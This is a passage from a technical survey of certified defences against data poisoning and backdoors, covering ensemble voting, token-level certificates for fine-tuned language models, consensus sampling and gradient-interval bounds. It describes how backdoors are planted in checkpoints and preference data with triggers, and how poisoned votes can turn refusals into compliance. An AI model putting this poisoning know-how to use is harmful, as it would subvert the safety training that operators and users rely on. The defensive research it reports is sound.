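DPA assumes that every poisoned example moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. This overstates the damage if the affected model wasn't voting for the winner, but with one model per shard, the attacker can pick shards whose models voted for it. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this harder by using each example to train several models.

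Finite Aggregation hashes the data into S × d small buckets and trains S × d models on d buckets each, so that every bucket also goes to d models. Each model still trains on 1/S of the data, and each example is still used by 1/S of the models. But an attacker who poisons a bucket now affects a fixed group of d models and can't choose them individually. Switching a model's vote to the rival label reduces the winner's lead over it by two if the model had voted for the winner, and by one if it had voted for a third label. If the model already votes for the rival, the attacker can't use it to reduce the lead.

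Suppose that 16 models share a bucket, and that 10 of them vote for the winner, four for the rival and two for other labels. Poisoning the bucket can reduce the lead by at most

10 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 22

votes, whereas the assumption behind DPA would allow 32. The certificate adds up this damage for the r worst buckets and checks whether the lead survives. The share of test images certified as correct rose by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on GTSRB. Accuracy without poisoning stayed about the same, but training cost d times as much.

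A plain majority vote also ignores how the models that voted for losing labels score the two leading ones. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the top two labels, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. For example, 50 models might cast 20 votes for "cat", 16 for "dog" and the other 14 for various labels with at most three votes each. The lead of four gives a certified radius of 1. If 12 of those 14 models score "cat" higher than "dog", the run-off ends 32 to 18, a lead of 14.

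The run-off also lets the attacker try to change which labels reach it. In this example, getting another label past "dog" would take at least seven changes, eliminating "cat" in the first round would take at least nine, and reversing the run-off result would take seven. The certified radius is always one less than the smallest of these numbers, so here it is 6.

Adding a run-off to DPA raised the certified share by up to 4.7 points on MNIST and about 3 on the other two datasets, with no extra training. It slightly lowered accuracy when no data was poisoned, because it relies on the second choices of models that got the image wrong. Rezaei and colleagues also tried training 32 models on each shard with different seeds and averaging their scores before the vote. The next table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that are both correct and certified, with 50 shards in DPA and the equivalent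 setting for Finite Aggregation.

| Method | Training cost (DPA = 1) | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1 | 58.1 | 46.4 | 33.5 | 19.4 |
| Finite Aggregation | 32 | 61.3 | 50.3 | 36.0 | 19.9 |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 32 | 62.6 | 52.6 | 38.8 | 22.0 |
| 32 models per shard, with run-off | 32 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 56.1 | 47.6 |

The last method is far ahead at 20 changes. Most of its advantage comes from the averaging, and the run-off accounts for less than four points. At least on this dataset, using the extra computation to improve the voters helped more than using it to refine the vote count.

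### Random subsets

Bagging is an older way of building ensembles, in which each model trains on examples drawn at random from the whole dataset. One example can then end up in many models, but the chance that it enters any particular one is small. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, base their certificate on this chance. If a model trains on m draws from N examples, of which the attacker has replaced r, it sees at least one replaced example with probability

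1 − (1 − r/N)ᵐ

The prediction is safe if the top label's vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the probability that a model's training sample includes a replaced image. If 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images are replaced and each model trains on 100 random draws, about 15.4% of models train on at least one replaced image, so the winner needs a lead of about 31 percentage points. In the experiment, 91.1% of test images were classified correctly with a sufficient lead. Jia and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius without assumptions about how the individual models learn.

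The vote shares in this proof are averages over all possible random subsets. There are too many subsets to train a model on each, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and estimated the shares from those. Their certificates therefore hold with 99.9% confidence across all 10,000 test images at once. Wang and colleagues object that a deployed model may receive an unlimited number of inputs, so the risk of a false certificate keeps growing.

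A replacement counts as one change in Jia and colleagues' analysis of bagging but as two in DPA's, so comparing the methods at the same number of changes can be unfair. On MNIST, DPA with 1,200 shards certifies 86.5% of test images against 100 replacements. It certifies 92.1% against 100 insertions or deletions, slightly more than bagging does, but bagging's figure also covers replacements. Similarly, Wang and colleagues report that DPA certifies over 46% of CIFAR-10 images against ten changes, compared with under 40% for methods based on random subsets, but DPA's figure would be about 34% against ten replacements.

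### One poisoned dataset for all inputs

All of these certificates treat each test input separately, as if the attacker could prepare a new poisoned dataset for every input. In reality, the attacker must use the same dataset for all inputs. If the attacker's budget is enough to change either of two predictions but not both at once, separate certificates cover neither prediction, even though at least one must stay unchanged.

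Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate how many predictions on a given test set a single attack could change. They search for the set of voters whose corruption would overturn the most predictions. An exact search is too slow for large test sets, so they divide the inputs into small groups, find the worst attack on each group and add up the number of predictions changed. This total can only overestimate the effect of a single attack, so the guarantee is still valid.

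For 50 voters on CIFAR-10 and a budget of ten changes, separate certificates covered 5,320 of 10,000 predictions, while the collective certificate guaranteed that at least 5,912 would stay the same. The collective certificate therefore left 13% fewer predictions at risk, compared with 27% fewer at the smallest budget tested. The relative gain shrinks as the budget grows because a single attack can then overturn more of the vulnerable predictions at once.

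A collective certificate suits an operator who cares about overall accuracy. It doesn't identify which predictions will survive, so it is little help to someone who needs a guarantee for one particular output.

Chen and colleagues also show that ordinary bagging with a fixed set of subsets is a poor defence, because some examples land in many subsets by chance. On CIFAR-10, with 50 subsets, its guarantee disappeared once an attacker could make five changes. Their alternative, hash bagging, assigns examples by hash so that each one is used to train only a limited number of models.

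### When the attacker can change only labels

Sometimes the attacker can mislabel examples but cannot add or alter the inputs, for instance if an operator hires contractors to label its own images. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case, SS-DPA, learns image features once, from all the images without their labels. Each voter then trains a classifier on these features, using the labels in its shard. The attacker cannot influence the features, so sharing them doesn't weaken the proof.

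On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, the shared features raised a single voter's accuracy from 23% to 76%. The vote reached 89% accuracy, and the median radius was 392 changed labels. With 250 shards, the median radius was 124, just below the ceiling of 125. Frozen layers can therefore make a certificate much stronger if they let each voter learn from less data.

In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi gave each voter a single label. The task was to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. They first sorted all the images into two clusters without using labels, so each voter needed its label only to match the clusters to the digits. The vote was correct on 95.5% of test images, and all of these were certified to stay correct even if an attacker changed 5,952 of the 13,007 labels.

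DPA and its variant both assume that one changed label is enough to turn a voter. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many labels the attacker would have to change in each shard to turn that shard's voter, then finds the fewest changes that would alter the result of the vote. In the earlier vote of 36 to 14, suppose turning any voter takes three changed labels. The attacker must turn at least 11 voters, which takes 33 changes, so the radius rises from 10 to 32.

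The calculation is feasible for extremely wide networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model. With suitable settings, that model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights don't depend on the labels. If there are two classes, the best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the prediction, and the number of flips needed to change the prediction gives the exact radius.

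With this method, ensembles of a few robust models can do better than ensembles of many. On CIFAR-10, the median radius was 219 changed labels with 10 shards and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. In several tests, a single robust model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble, which led Mohgaonkar and colleagues to ask whether splitting the data helps at all.

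For now, the answer applies only to particular models. These results used strong regularisation, which limits the influence of each example. With weak regularisation, more shards did increase the radius. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and don't cover inserted examples. On CIFAR-10, both medians are also lower than Levine and Feizi's 392, which used 1,000 shards and a different classifier. Still, the work shows that much of the need for large ensembles comes from assuming nothing about the models that vote.

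### What the proof takes on trust

The proof for DPA requires only that each model depend on nothing except its own shard and things the attacker cannot change. It therefore holds whether each model is trained with full fine-tuning, LoRA or frozen layers. The choice affects the certificate only through the votes, by making the models more or less accurate and more or less likely to agree.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends DPA to networks of linked objects and separates objects known to be clean from those that may be poisoned. An operator with a set of carefully checked examples can give them to every voter and split only the rest. The extension also allows the hash to send one object to several shards, in which case each poisoned object can change that many votes.

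The certified answer may be wrong, as with any certificate of unchanged output. If 45 of 50 models mistake a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees that a few poisoned examples cannot change the ensemble's wrong answer.

The certificate covers backdoors as long as the vote on the triggered input has a large enough lead. The operator can count the votes on any input that arrives, triggered or not, and the radius then applies to that input. Wang and Feizi note one condition: the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) jointly certifies against attackers who alter both the training data and the test input. Its method relies on randomness in training, such as added noise, to limit the effect of each example, and can include DPA as a component.

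The most serious gap for fine-tuned language models is that all the voters normally start from the same checkpoint θ₀, so the certificate holds only if θ₀ is not poisoned. Jia and colleagues used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet to improve their results on CIFAR-10, and they state that they assume this network is not poisoned.

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in that checkpoint, and it survives fine-tuning in all 50 voters. On a triggered input, all 50 vote for the attacker's answer, with a certified radius of at least 24. The certificate correctly guarantees that no 24 changes to the fine-tuning data would alter the output, even though that output is the attacker's. Fine-tuning on clean shards may not remove the backdoor. In Luong and Chen's tests, LoRA training on clean data almost never removed an existing one.

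An operator could start different voters from different checkpoints. If each of five checkpoints supplied 10 of the 50 voters, a single poisoned checkpoint could change at most 10 votes. A vote of 36 to 14 could then narrow to 26 to 24, which keeps the same winner but leaves no margin for poisoned fine-tuning data. This limit assumes the checkpoints are independent, but models from different developers may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

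## Certificates for fine-tuned language models, with and without frozen layers

An ensemble of image classifiers needs only one vote per image because each classifier gives a single label. Language models write their answers one token at a time, so an operator who has fine-tuned one model per shard can let the models vote on every token. Ghitu and Wicker point out two reasons why the certificate for labels doesn't carry over to this kind of voting.

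Each vote depends on the text written so far. Suppose the second token of an answer wins narrowly and the fifth wins by a wide margin. If poison changes the second token, the models continue a different sentence, so the wide margin on the original sentence no longer protects the fifth token.

The label certificate also counts every change in the answer as damage. Advice on cleaning a kitchen can begin with "You should" or "To sanitize", as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and proving that the ensemble will always give the same one is much more than safety requires.

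### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify two separate properties. Write F(x; D) for the answer that an ensemble trained on D gives to prompt x. The answer is stable for L tokens if

for all D′ in ℬᵣ(D): the first L tokens of F(x; D′) and F(x; D) are the same

It is valid with respect to a harmful text h if

for all D′ in ℬᵣ(D): F(x; D′) does not begin with h

Stability suits answers in which every detail counts, such as the quantity of a chemical, while validity suits refusals, which can be worded in many equally good ways. A stability certificate guarantees only that the output is unchanged, so it can hold for a harmful answer. Validity avoids this weakness because no validity certificate exists if the ensemble already produces h.

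### Counting votes against one target

Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), their algorithm for validity, calculates how many models an attacker must control to make a chosen token win the vote. Like the basic vote proof, it assumes that one poisoned example lets the attacker control one model.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first token after a harmful request. Nine vote for "I", seven for "Sorry", three for "As" and one for "Sure". The first three of these begin refusals, and the attacker wants "Sure" to win. The attack that changes the fewest votes moves one vote at a time to "Sure", each time from whichever token is leading.

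| Changed votes | "I" | "Sorry" | "As" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Five changes bring "Sure" level with "Sorry", and a sixth puts "Sure" ahead. The certified radius for validity is therefore 4, or 5 if the tie-breaking order favours "Sorry". The radius for stability is 0, because a single change could tie "I" with "Sorry", although that would only replace one refusal with another. Comparing "Sure" with the leading token alone would give a radius of 3, because that comparison leaves out the changes the attacker needs to bring down "Sorry" as well.

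The preprint's closed formula counts votes the target already has as votes the attacker must still win. For a vote of 12 to 8, it returns at least 8, although three changes are enough for the runner-up to win. An implementation should follow the step-by-step count instead.

### From one token to a whole answer

Stability certificates for single tokens combine into one for the whole answer. If no attack within the budget can change the first token, the models vote on the second token after the same text as they would without an attack, so the margin measured for that vote still applies. The same reasoning holds for each later token. The radius for L tokens is therefore the smallest single-token radius, and one close vote anywhere in the answer limits the whole certificate.

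For validity, the operator feeds the models the first tokens of the harmful text and checks whether an attacker could make them produce the next token. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius over all positions. This is sound but stricter than necessary to rule out the complete text, because a single poisoned dataset would have to win the vote at every position. If the radii at three positions are 9, 2 and 0, no attack with nine changes can produce all three tokens. The smallest radius is relevant when users can write the beginning of the model's answer, as some services allow.

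Either way, the certificate covers only the listed text in the listed context. If the same advice about bleach follows a different opening sentence, the models vote in a different context, so the operator would have to check it separately. The operator would also have to check each paraphrase of the advice.

Voting on every token is also slow because each model must wait for the others before continuing. In the phrase-level version, each model writes several tokens on its own, and the ensemble votes on the whole phrase. The same proof applies with phrases in place of labels. However, phrases that differ by one word count as different votes, so the votes are split among more phrases as the phrases get longer.

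With five-token phrases, Ghitu and Wicker obtained guarantees similar to those from token-level voting, and checking validity took about a fifth of the computation. Later phrases had larger radii than earlier ones because the models tended to settle into the same stock refusal, especially when the shards were small. Part of a large radius can therefore come from agreement on an uninformative answer.

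The multi-turn version relies on the attacker having to use the same poisoned dataset for the whole conversation. If a user asks "Are you sure?" after a dangerous answer, the attacker must also win the vote on the reply. The calculation adapts Chen and colleagues' collective certificate from test images to prompts.

### Choosing tools with 500 models

The largest experiment tested agents that call external software. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of requests and tool calls, covering 150 tools, into 500 shards of 100 examples. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model with one billion parameters, on each shard using rank-8 LoRA adapters. They counted every valid call other than the ensemble's output as a harmful target.

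The experiment was run twice, once with adapters in all layers and once with the first 13 layers frozen. Comparing the two runs gives a rare direct measurement of how freezing layers affects a certificate.

| | Untuned model | All layers adapted | Last three layers adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool chosen (%) | 40 | 67 | 54 |
| Median certified radius | not measured | 249 | 163 |
| Radius as a share of the data (%) | not measured | 0.50 | 0.33 |
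| Time per answer on one GPU | 0.3 s | 150 s | about 25 s |

The largest possible radius with 500 voters is 249, so the models agreed completely or almost completely on at least half of the test requests. They weren't necessarily right, since the ensemble chose the wrong tool for a third of the requests.

### What freezing did to the vote

Freezing doesn't affect the vote proof, so the loss of radius must come from the votes. If each of S models votes for the winner with probability p and for the strongest rival with probability q, the radius is roughly

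S(p − q) / 2

A radius of 163 with 500 models corresponds to a lead of about 65% of the votes, compared with nearly 100% when all layers were trained.

This is probably because the frozen models learned less from their 100 examples. Their lower layers kept representing requests as they did before fine-tuning, and three trainable layers had to pick the right tool from those representations. Models that only partly learn a task make different mistakes depending on which examples they saw, so they disagree more.

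But the radius falls and then recovers as the trainable set grows from nothing to three layers to the whole model. If the operator froze everything, all 500 models would be identical and always vote unanimously (assuming they choose their outputs deterministically). The median radius would be 249 again, with an accuracy of 40%. A large radius is therefore no sign of a good ensemble unless the accuracy is reported with it.

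Freezing can also enlarge the margin, as Levine and Feizi's shared image features did. With 50 shards of CIFAR-10, these features raised the median radius from 9 to the maximum of 25. With 100 shards of German traffic signs, they raised it from 4 to the maximum of 50, because a single voter's accuracy rose from 36% to 95%.

The two comparisons differ in what the frozen layers contributed. Levine and Feizi's fixed features were learned from all the unlabelled images, so each voter had features it could not have learned from its own shard. Because those features depend on the whole set of images, the radius of 25 covers only changed labels, whereas the radius of 9 covers inserted and deleted images. In the tool-calling experiment, the versions with and without frozen layers started from the same pretrained model, so freezing added no information. It also removed most of the voters' capacity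 to adapt.

Freezing should therefore help a certificate when the frozen features already suit the task and the shards are too small to improve them, and hurt when the task requires changes to lower layers. The OLMo result shows that freezing can reduce the radius by as much as a third, but not whether the cause is the position of the trainable layers or the smaller number of trainable parameters. Testing adapters of rank 1 or 2 in every layer would separate the two explanations, because they have about as many trainable parameters as rank-8 adapters in three layers. The result also covers only one model, one dataset and one choice of layers, so it doesn't show how common such a loss is.

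### Certifying aligned chat models

Ghitu and Wicker also certified models during alignment. They used preference data from Anthropic that gives two answers to each prompt, one harmless and the other more helpful but possibly unsafe. They trained ensembles of 20 shards with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer of each pair more likely. For validity, the possibly unsafe answer was the target to rule out. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose first token they could certify.

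| Model | Property and method | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability, plain vote | 94.6 | 70.2 | 45.5 |
| OLMo-1B | Stability, run-off | 100 | 96.3 | 62.0 |
| OLMo-1B | Validity, TPA | 100 | 99.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability, plain vote | 86.3 | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability, run-off | 100 | 90.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | Validity, TPA | 100 | 98.5 | 26.2 |
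| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability, plain vote | 91.8 | 67.4 | 22.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability, run-off | 100 | 94.8 | 53.9 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Validity, TPA | 100 | 95.6 | 38.6 |

A plain vote certifies far more prompts for validity than for stability against five changes. But at nine changes, the run-off method of Rezaei and colleagues certifies more prompts against any change than TPA does against one particular change. A validity certificate for run-off voting might therefore cover more prompts than either method.

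The first token matters a great deal for refusals, because many attacks work by replacing "Sorry" with "Sure". The stability guarantees don't extend far beyond it. Against a single poisoned example, the certified part of an answer averaged about six tokens with a plain vote and eight with the run-off. Against nine poisoned examples, it was about one token with the run-off. The validity guarantees extended further, covering 20 to 25 tokens of the unsafe answer against one change and eight or nine tokens against nine changes.

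These models also generated tokens with some randomness, but a vote certificate requires both training and prediction to be deterministic. An operator who wants sampled text has to fix every voter's random seed in advance.

The multi-turn results are less convincing. For stability, the collective calculation added a few percentage points at small budgets. For validity, it reportedly raised the certified share at nine changes to between 92.6 and 99%, which seems inconsistent with the table. When prompts were certified individually, 74% of Gemma's had no certificate at nine changes. The hardest of these to overturn would have 17 votes for a refusal token and three for other harmless tokens. Corrupting nine models would overturn such a prompt whenever all nine came from the 17, which happens in about one in seven random choices of nine models. On average, a random choice would therefore overturn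 at least 10% of all prompts. Some particular choice must do at least as well, so a sound collective certificate could cover at most about 89% of prompts, less than the 95.5% reported for Gemma.

The two calculations seem to have used slightly different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The printed optimisation problem also reverses a condition. It treats models that don't yet vote for the target as useless to the attacker, while the proof excludes those that already do. Until someone recomputes these figures, the single-prompt certificates are safer to rely on.

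Ghitu and Wicker conclude that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than preference training, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of the training method. The supervised models chose among tools in an ensemble of 500, while the preference-trained models wrote free text in ensembles of 20.

### A backdoor too large for the certificate

Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than can be certified with 20 shards. The poisoned answers mentioned one of four subjects (immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla), and the trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. They measured how much more often the subject came up on triggered prompts than it did in a model trained on clean data.

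The attack succeeded less often against ensembles than against single models in all 24 comparisons across models, subjects and sampling temperatures. At the higher temperature, its success rate ranged from 3% to 49% on single models and from 0% to 6% on ensembles.

Voting may well be part of the reason, because the attacker needs most of the models to output the name at the same point in the text, and models that have learned the backdoor imperfectly may insert it in different places. But each model in the ensemble was also trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model. In the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, so smaller shards could weaken the attack even without voting. Testing one member of the ensemble by itself would show how much voting adds.

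The paper also used an existing attack designed for single models. An adaptive attacker would choose a behaviour that takes few examples to learn and always appears at the same position, such as a fixed first word.

### A bound without a list of harmful texts

Validity requires the operator to name the harmful texts in advance. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) offers a different kind of guarantee that doesn't. It combines k models, of which it assumes that some number s are safe, without knowing which ones. The procedure draws a complete answer y from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

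(average of the s smallest values of pᵢ(y)) / (average of all k values of pᵢ(y))

where pᵢ(y) is the probability that model i gives to y. If it rejects the answer, it draws another, and after R rejections it gives no answer at all.

The probability of drawing y in any round is the average in the denominator, so this cancels out. The probability of drawing and accepting y is the average of its s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed its average over any particular s models, including the safe ones. Over R rounds this gives

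P(harmful answer) ≤ R × (average probability of a harmful answer among the safe models)

Applying this to models trained on separate shards gives a certificate against poisoning. With 20 shards and three poisoned examples, at least 17 models are unaffected, so the operator sets s to 17. If those 17 give harmful answers to a prompt 0.1% of the time on average and R is 10, the risk of a harmful answer is at most 1%, regardless of what the other three models have learned or how they word their answers.

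The bound is only as good as the untouched models, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken their refusals too. The procedure may also return no answer most of the time, because a long answer that is likely under one model can be very improbable under the others, even when all their answers have the same content. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure with two models that each began their answers with a different word. Under the assumption that only one of the two was safe, the procedure rejected every answer.

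### The cost of an answer

Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed their 500 tool-calling models in under two hours on one GPU, but answering a single request took 150 seconds. Spreading the models over many GPUs would bring the wait back to 0.3 seconds but would not reduce the total computation.

Frozen layers reduce the computation needed because they are identical in all 500 models, so the operator can run them once and share the result. For each token, 500 fully adapted models need 500 × 16 = 8,000 layer computations, while 500 partly frozen models need 13 + 500 × 3 = 1,513. This is about 5.3 times fewer, close to the measured speed-up of up to 5.9 times. Sharing works only while all models continue the same text, so phrase-level voting would lose some of the saving.

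Using fewer but more robust models, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues did to defend against changed labels, would be better still. They say the next step is to develop certificates for networks of ordinary width.

### Distilling the vote into one model

An operator could also use the ensemble only once, to label a set of prompts, and then train a single model on the labels. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) introduced this arrangement, called PATE, to protect privacy. "Teachers" trained on disjoint parts of the data vote on a fixed number of labels for one "student". *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) describes the student as having access only to public data and those labels.

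The same design could carry a certificate against poisoning. Let x₁, …, xₙ be prompts that the attacker can't influence, and r(xᵢ) the certified radius of the ensemble's answer to xᵢ. Suppose the operator trains the student from a trusted checkpoint, with a fixed seed and order. If no dataset in the attacker's budget can change any of the n answers, then the student's training data are always the same, and so are all of its weights. Its certified radius is therefore at least

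min(r(x₁), …, r(xₙ))

This guarantee is stronger than the ensemble's because it holds for every input at once, including triggered inputs that nobody has tested, and for whole answers of any length. The student also needs no more compute to run than an ordinary model.

There is some evidence that a student model can learn what its teachers agree on. Narang and colleagues trained one teacher on each of several data sources, then trained a student on answers generated from the tokens that the teachers jointly supported. In one test, every source taught its teacher to end with a joke, and each also taught its own unwanted opening word. The combined teachers produced the joke's marker in 305 of 320 answers and the student in 301, and neither produced an unwanted opening. In another test, up to three of four teachers had learned to give bad medical advice. Students gave such advice in 2.5 to 5%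 of their answers and classified requests about as well as the teachers.

Their method has no certificate, however. It samples from the teachers' combined probabilities, which shift slightly whenever any teacher changes, and it takes its prompts from the same sources that may be poisoned. A certified version would need hard votes and independent prompts, and it would have to either drop the random noise that PATE adds to votes for privacy or fix that noise in advance. It would also have to keep the shards separate. *SafeNet* (2022) notes that one extension of PATE can't guarantee robustness to poisoning because it lets information pass between the owners' training sets.

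The harder problem is that the formula takes a minimum, so a single uncertified label voids the guarantee. If each of 1,000 labels independently had a 99% chance of being certified, the chance that all of them were certified would be about 1 in 23,000. The large median radius in the tool-calling experiment helps little here, because the guarantee depends on the prompt with the smallest radius.

Discarding prompts with close votes can solve this problem only if the attacker cannot change which prompts are kept. Suppose the operator keeps every prompt whose winning answer leads by at least T votes. An attacker with r changes can shift any lead by up to 2r votes, which could move a prompt across the threshold and change the student's training set. The certificate therefore holds only if the operator chose T before seeing the votes and no prompt has a lead within 2r votes of T. For ten changes,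 no lead can be within 20 votes of T. An ensemble of 500 that is usually unanimous might meet this condition, but an ensemble of 20 could not.

A collective certificate would relax the requirement by proving that an attacker can change at most, say, five of the 1,000 labels at once. Those changes could still poison the student, so a separate proof would have to show that changing up to five labels can't alter the student's behaviour.

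For now, the argument also works better for short labels, such as tool names or yes-or-no decisions, than for longer text. The student's data stay the same only if entire answers are stable, and the certified part of a chat answer was under nine tokens even against one poisoned example.

Validity can't replace stability in this argument because, although it would guarantee that the student never trains on a listed harmful answer, the attacker could still choose among the harmless ones. Narang and colleagues trained models on number sequences written by a model with a hidden preference for pandas or eagles. The trained models picked up the preference even though the sequences never mentioned either animal.

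## Bounding how far poisoned examples can move the weights

A training example affects a model only through its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights, and each training step moves the weights only a little. A proof that tracks these steps can certify a single model. Proofs based on voting need many models because they assume that one poisoned example can change a voting model in any way the attacker likes.

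The reachable set contains every θ = M(D′, θ₀) that training could produce from a dataset D′ within the attacker's budget. If every θ in this set gives the same output on an input, no attack within the budget can change that output. Nobody can compute the set exactly for a network of realistic size, but a proof that holds for a larger set containing it is just as valid.

### An interval for every weight

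Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, enclose the reachable set in a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, runs alongside ordinary training. Both limits start at the weight's initial value. For every batch of b examples, the method then does the following:

1. It runs each example through the network with intervals in place of weights, which gives a range for every activation and for the output.
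2. It works backwards through the network in the same way to get a range for each example's gradient.
3. It finds the smallest and largest average gradient that an attacker could cause by tampering with n of the b examples.
4. It moves each weight's limits. With learning rate α, the lower limit changes by −α times the largest average gradient, and the upper limit by −α times the smallest.

The ranges from the second step already cover tampering in earlier batches, because the weight intervals contain its effects. The third step accounts for tampering in the current batch. If the attacker can change examples only slightly, the method calculates how far such a change could raise each example's gradient and adds the n largest increases. It does this separately for every weight, although a real attacker must pick the same n examples for all weights. The resulting box therefore contains every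 outcome the attacker could cause but may be much larger than necessary.

After training, the operator runs a new input through the network using the final weight intervals. The prediction is safe if the winning label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label. The same intervals can be used for any number of inputs, including inputs with a trigger.

The proof assumes that the attacker cannot influence the starting weights, the order of the examples, or settings such as the learning rate. A replaced example counts as one change in the proof but as two in ℬᵣ.

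### Why arbitrary examples require clipping

An attacker who can write any example can give it a gradient of any size, as the target T did in the earlier two-dimensional example. No finite interval would then contain the result. Against such an attacker, training has to clip: it replaces every entry of an example's gradient that is above κ with κ, and every entry below −κ with −κ. The largest possible average gradient is then

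(sum of the b − n largest upper limits + nκ) / b

and the smallest follows in the same way, with the b − n smallest lower limits and −nκ. The certificate applies only to a model trained with this clipping, which also weakens the influence of good examples with large gradients.

Clipping alone keeps every weight within Tακ of its starting value after T steps, even if all the data are poisoned. This is a norm limit like those discussed earlier, and it does not depend on the number of poisoned examples. Accounting for that number gives much narrower intervals when n is small compared with b.

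### Two steps with one weight

Suppose a model predicts wx, where w is the only trainable weight, and training minimises half the squared error. The gradient for an example (x, y) is x(wx − y). Every clean example has x = 1 and y = 1, so its gradient is w − 1. Training starts at w = 0 with batches of 10, a learning rate of 0.5 and κ = 2. The attacker can replace one example per batch.

In the first batch, every clean gradient is −1, so w would rise to 0.5 without an attack. If an attacker replaces one example, the nine clean examples contribute −9 to the sum and the poisoned one contributes between −2 and 2. The average is then between −1.1 and −0.7, and w ends between 0.35 and 0.55.

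In the second batch, a clean gradient can be anything from 0.35 − 1 = −0.65 to 0.55 − 1 = −0.45. The limits on the average are

smallest: (9 × (−0.65) − 2) / 10 = −0.785
largest: (9 × (−0.45) + 2) / 10 = −0.205

so the new limits on w are

lower: 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.205 = 0.4525
upper: 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.785 = 0.9425

Clean training would give w = 0.75. On the input x = 1, the output equals w. If the model answers "yes" whenever its output is above 0.4, that answer has a certificate, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it does not.

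Yet no such attack can push the output below 0.5. The lower limit combines a starting weight of 0.35 with the gradient for a weight of 0.55, but w can't have both values at once. Calculating the same two steps exactly shows how much this loosens the limit.

| Calculation | Range of w after two steps | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | 0.4525 to 0.9425 | 0.49 |
| Exact, one replacement in each batch | 0.5425 to 0.8525 | 0.31 |
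| Exact, one replacement in total | 0.625 to 0.825 | 0.20 |

The error also compounds. In real training, different values of w move closer together because a weight that is too low gets a larger upward update. Interval arithmetic does not account for this, so its limits move apart. After five steps the interval is 2.4 wide, while the exact range for one replacement per batch is never wider than 0.45. Sosnin and colleagues accordingly found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual.

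### Budgets per batch and per dataset

The method allows for n poisoned examples in every batch because it doesn't track how many the attacker has already used. But the guarantee covers only n poisoned examples in the whole dataset, since all of them might land in the same batch.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, note that an operator can get a stronger guarantee if the attacker has no control over the order of the data and the poisoned examples are spread at random. If 100 poisoned examples fall at random into 100 equal batches, the chance that any batch receives more than six is below 1%. For one pass over the data, a certificate that allows six poisoned examples per batch (n = 6) therefore covers all 100 with at least 99% probability.

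### What freezing adds to the bound

A frozen weight has an interval of width zero throughout training. If the operator freezes the first m layers, their activations are exact numbers for every example, and uncertainty enters only at the first trainable layer.

Restricting which weights can change matters because the ranges of possible values multiply from layer to layer. Take a chain of ten layers, each with a single weight that could be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. Together they multiply the input by anything from 0.35 to 2.59. If nine of the weights are frozen at 1, the range is 0.9 to 1.1. Wider layers also widen the range, since each unit adds up more uncertain terms. When Sosnin and colleagues trained networks to predict household electricity use, the guarantees against the same attack became weaker as the networks grew wider or deeper.

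For this kind of proof, where the trainable weights are may matter more than how many there are. LoRA trains few weights, but operators usually add adapters throughout the model. Once the first adapter has an interval of nonzero width, every later activation is uncertain, and the frozen matrices pass that uncertainty on. The adapter's update BA is also a product of two uncertain matrices.

Training only an output layer on frozen activations avoids both problems. For the usual classification loss, the gradient of the weight that connects activation hⱼ to a label is

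(p − y)hⱼ

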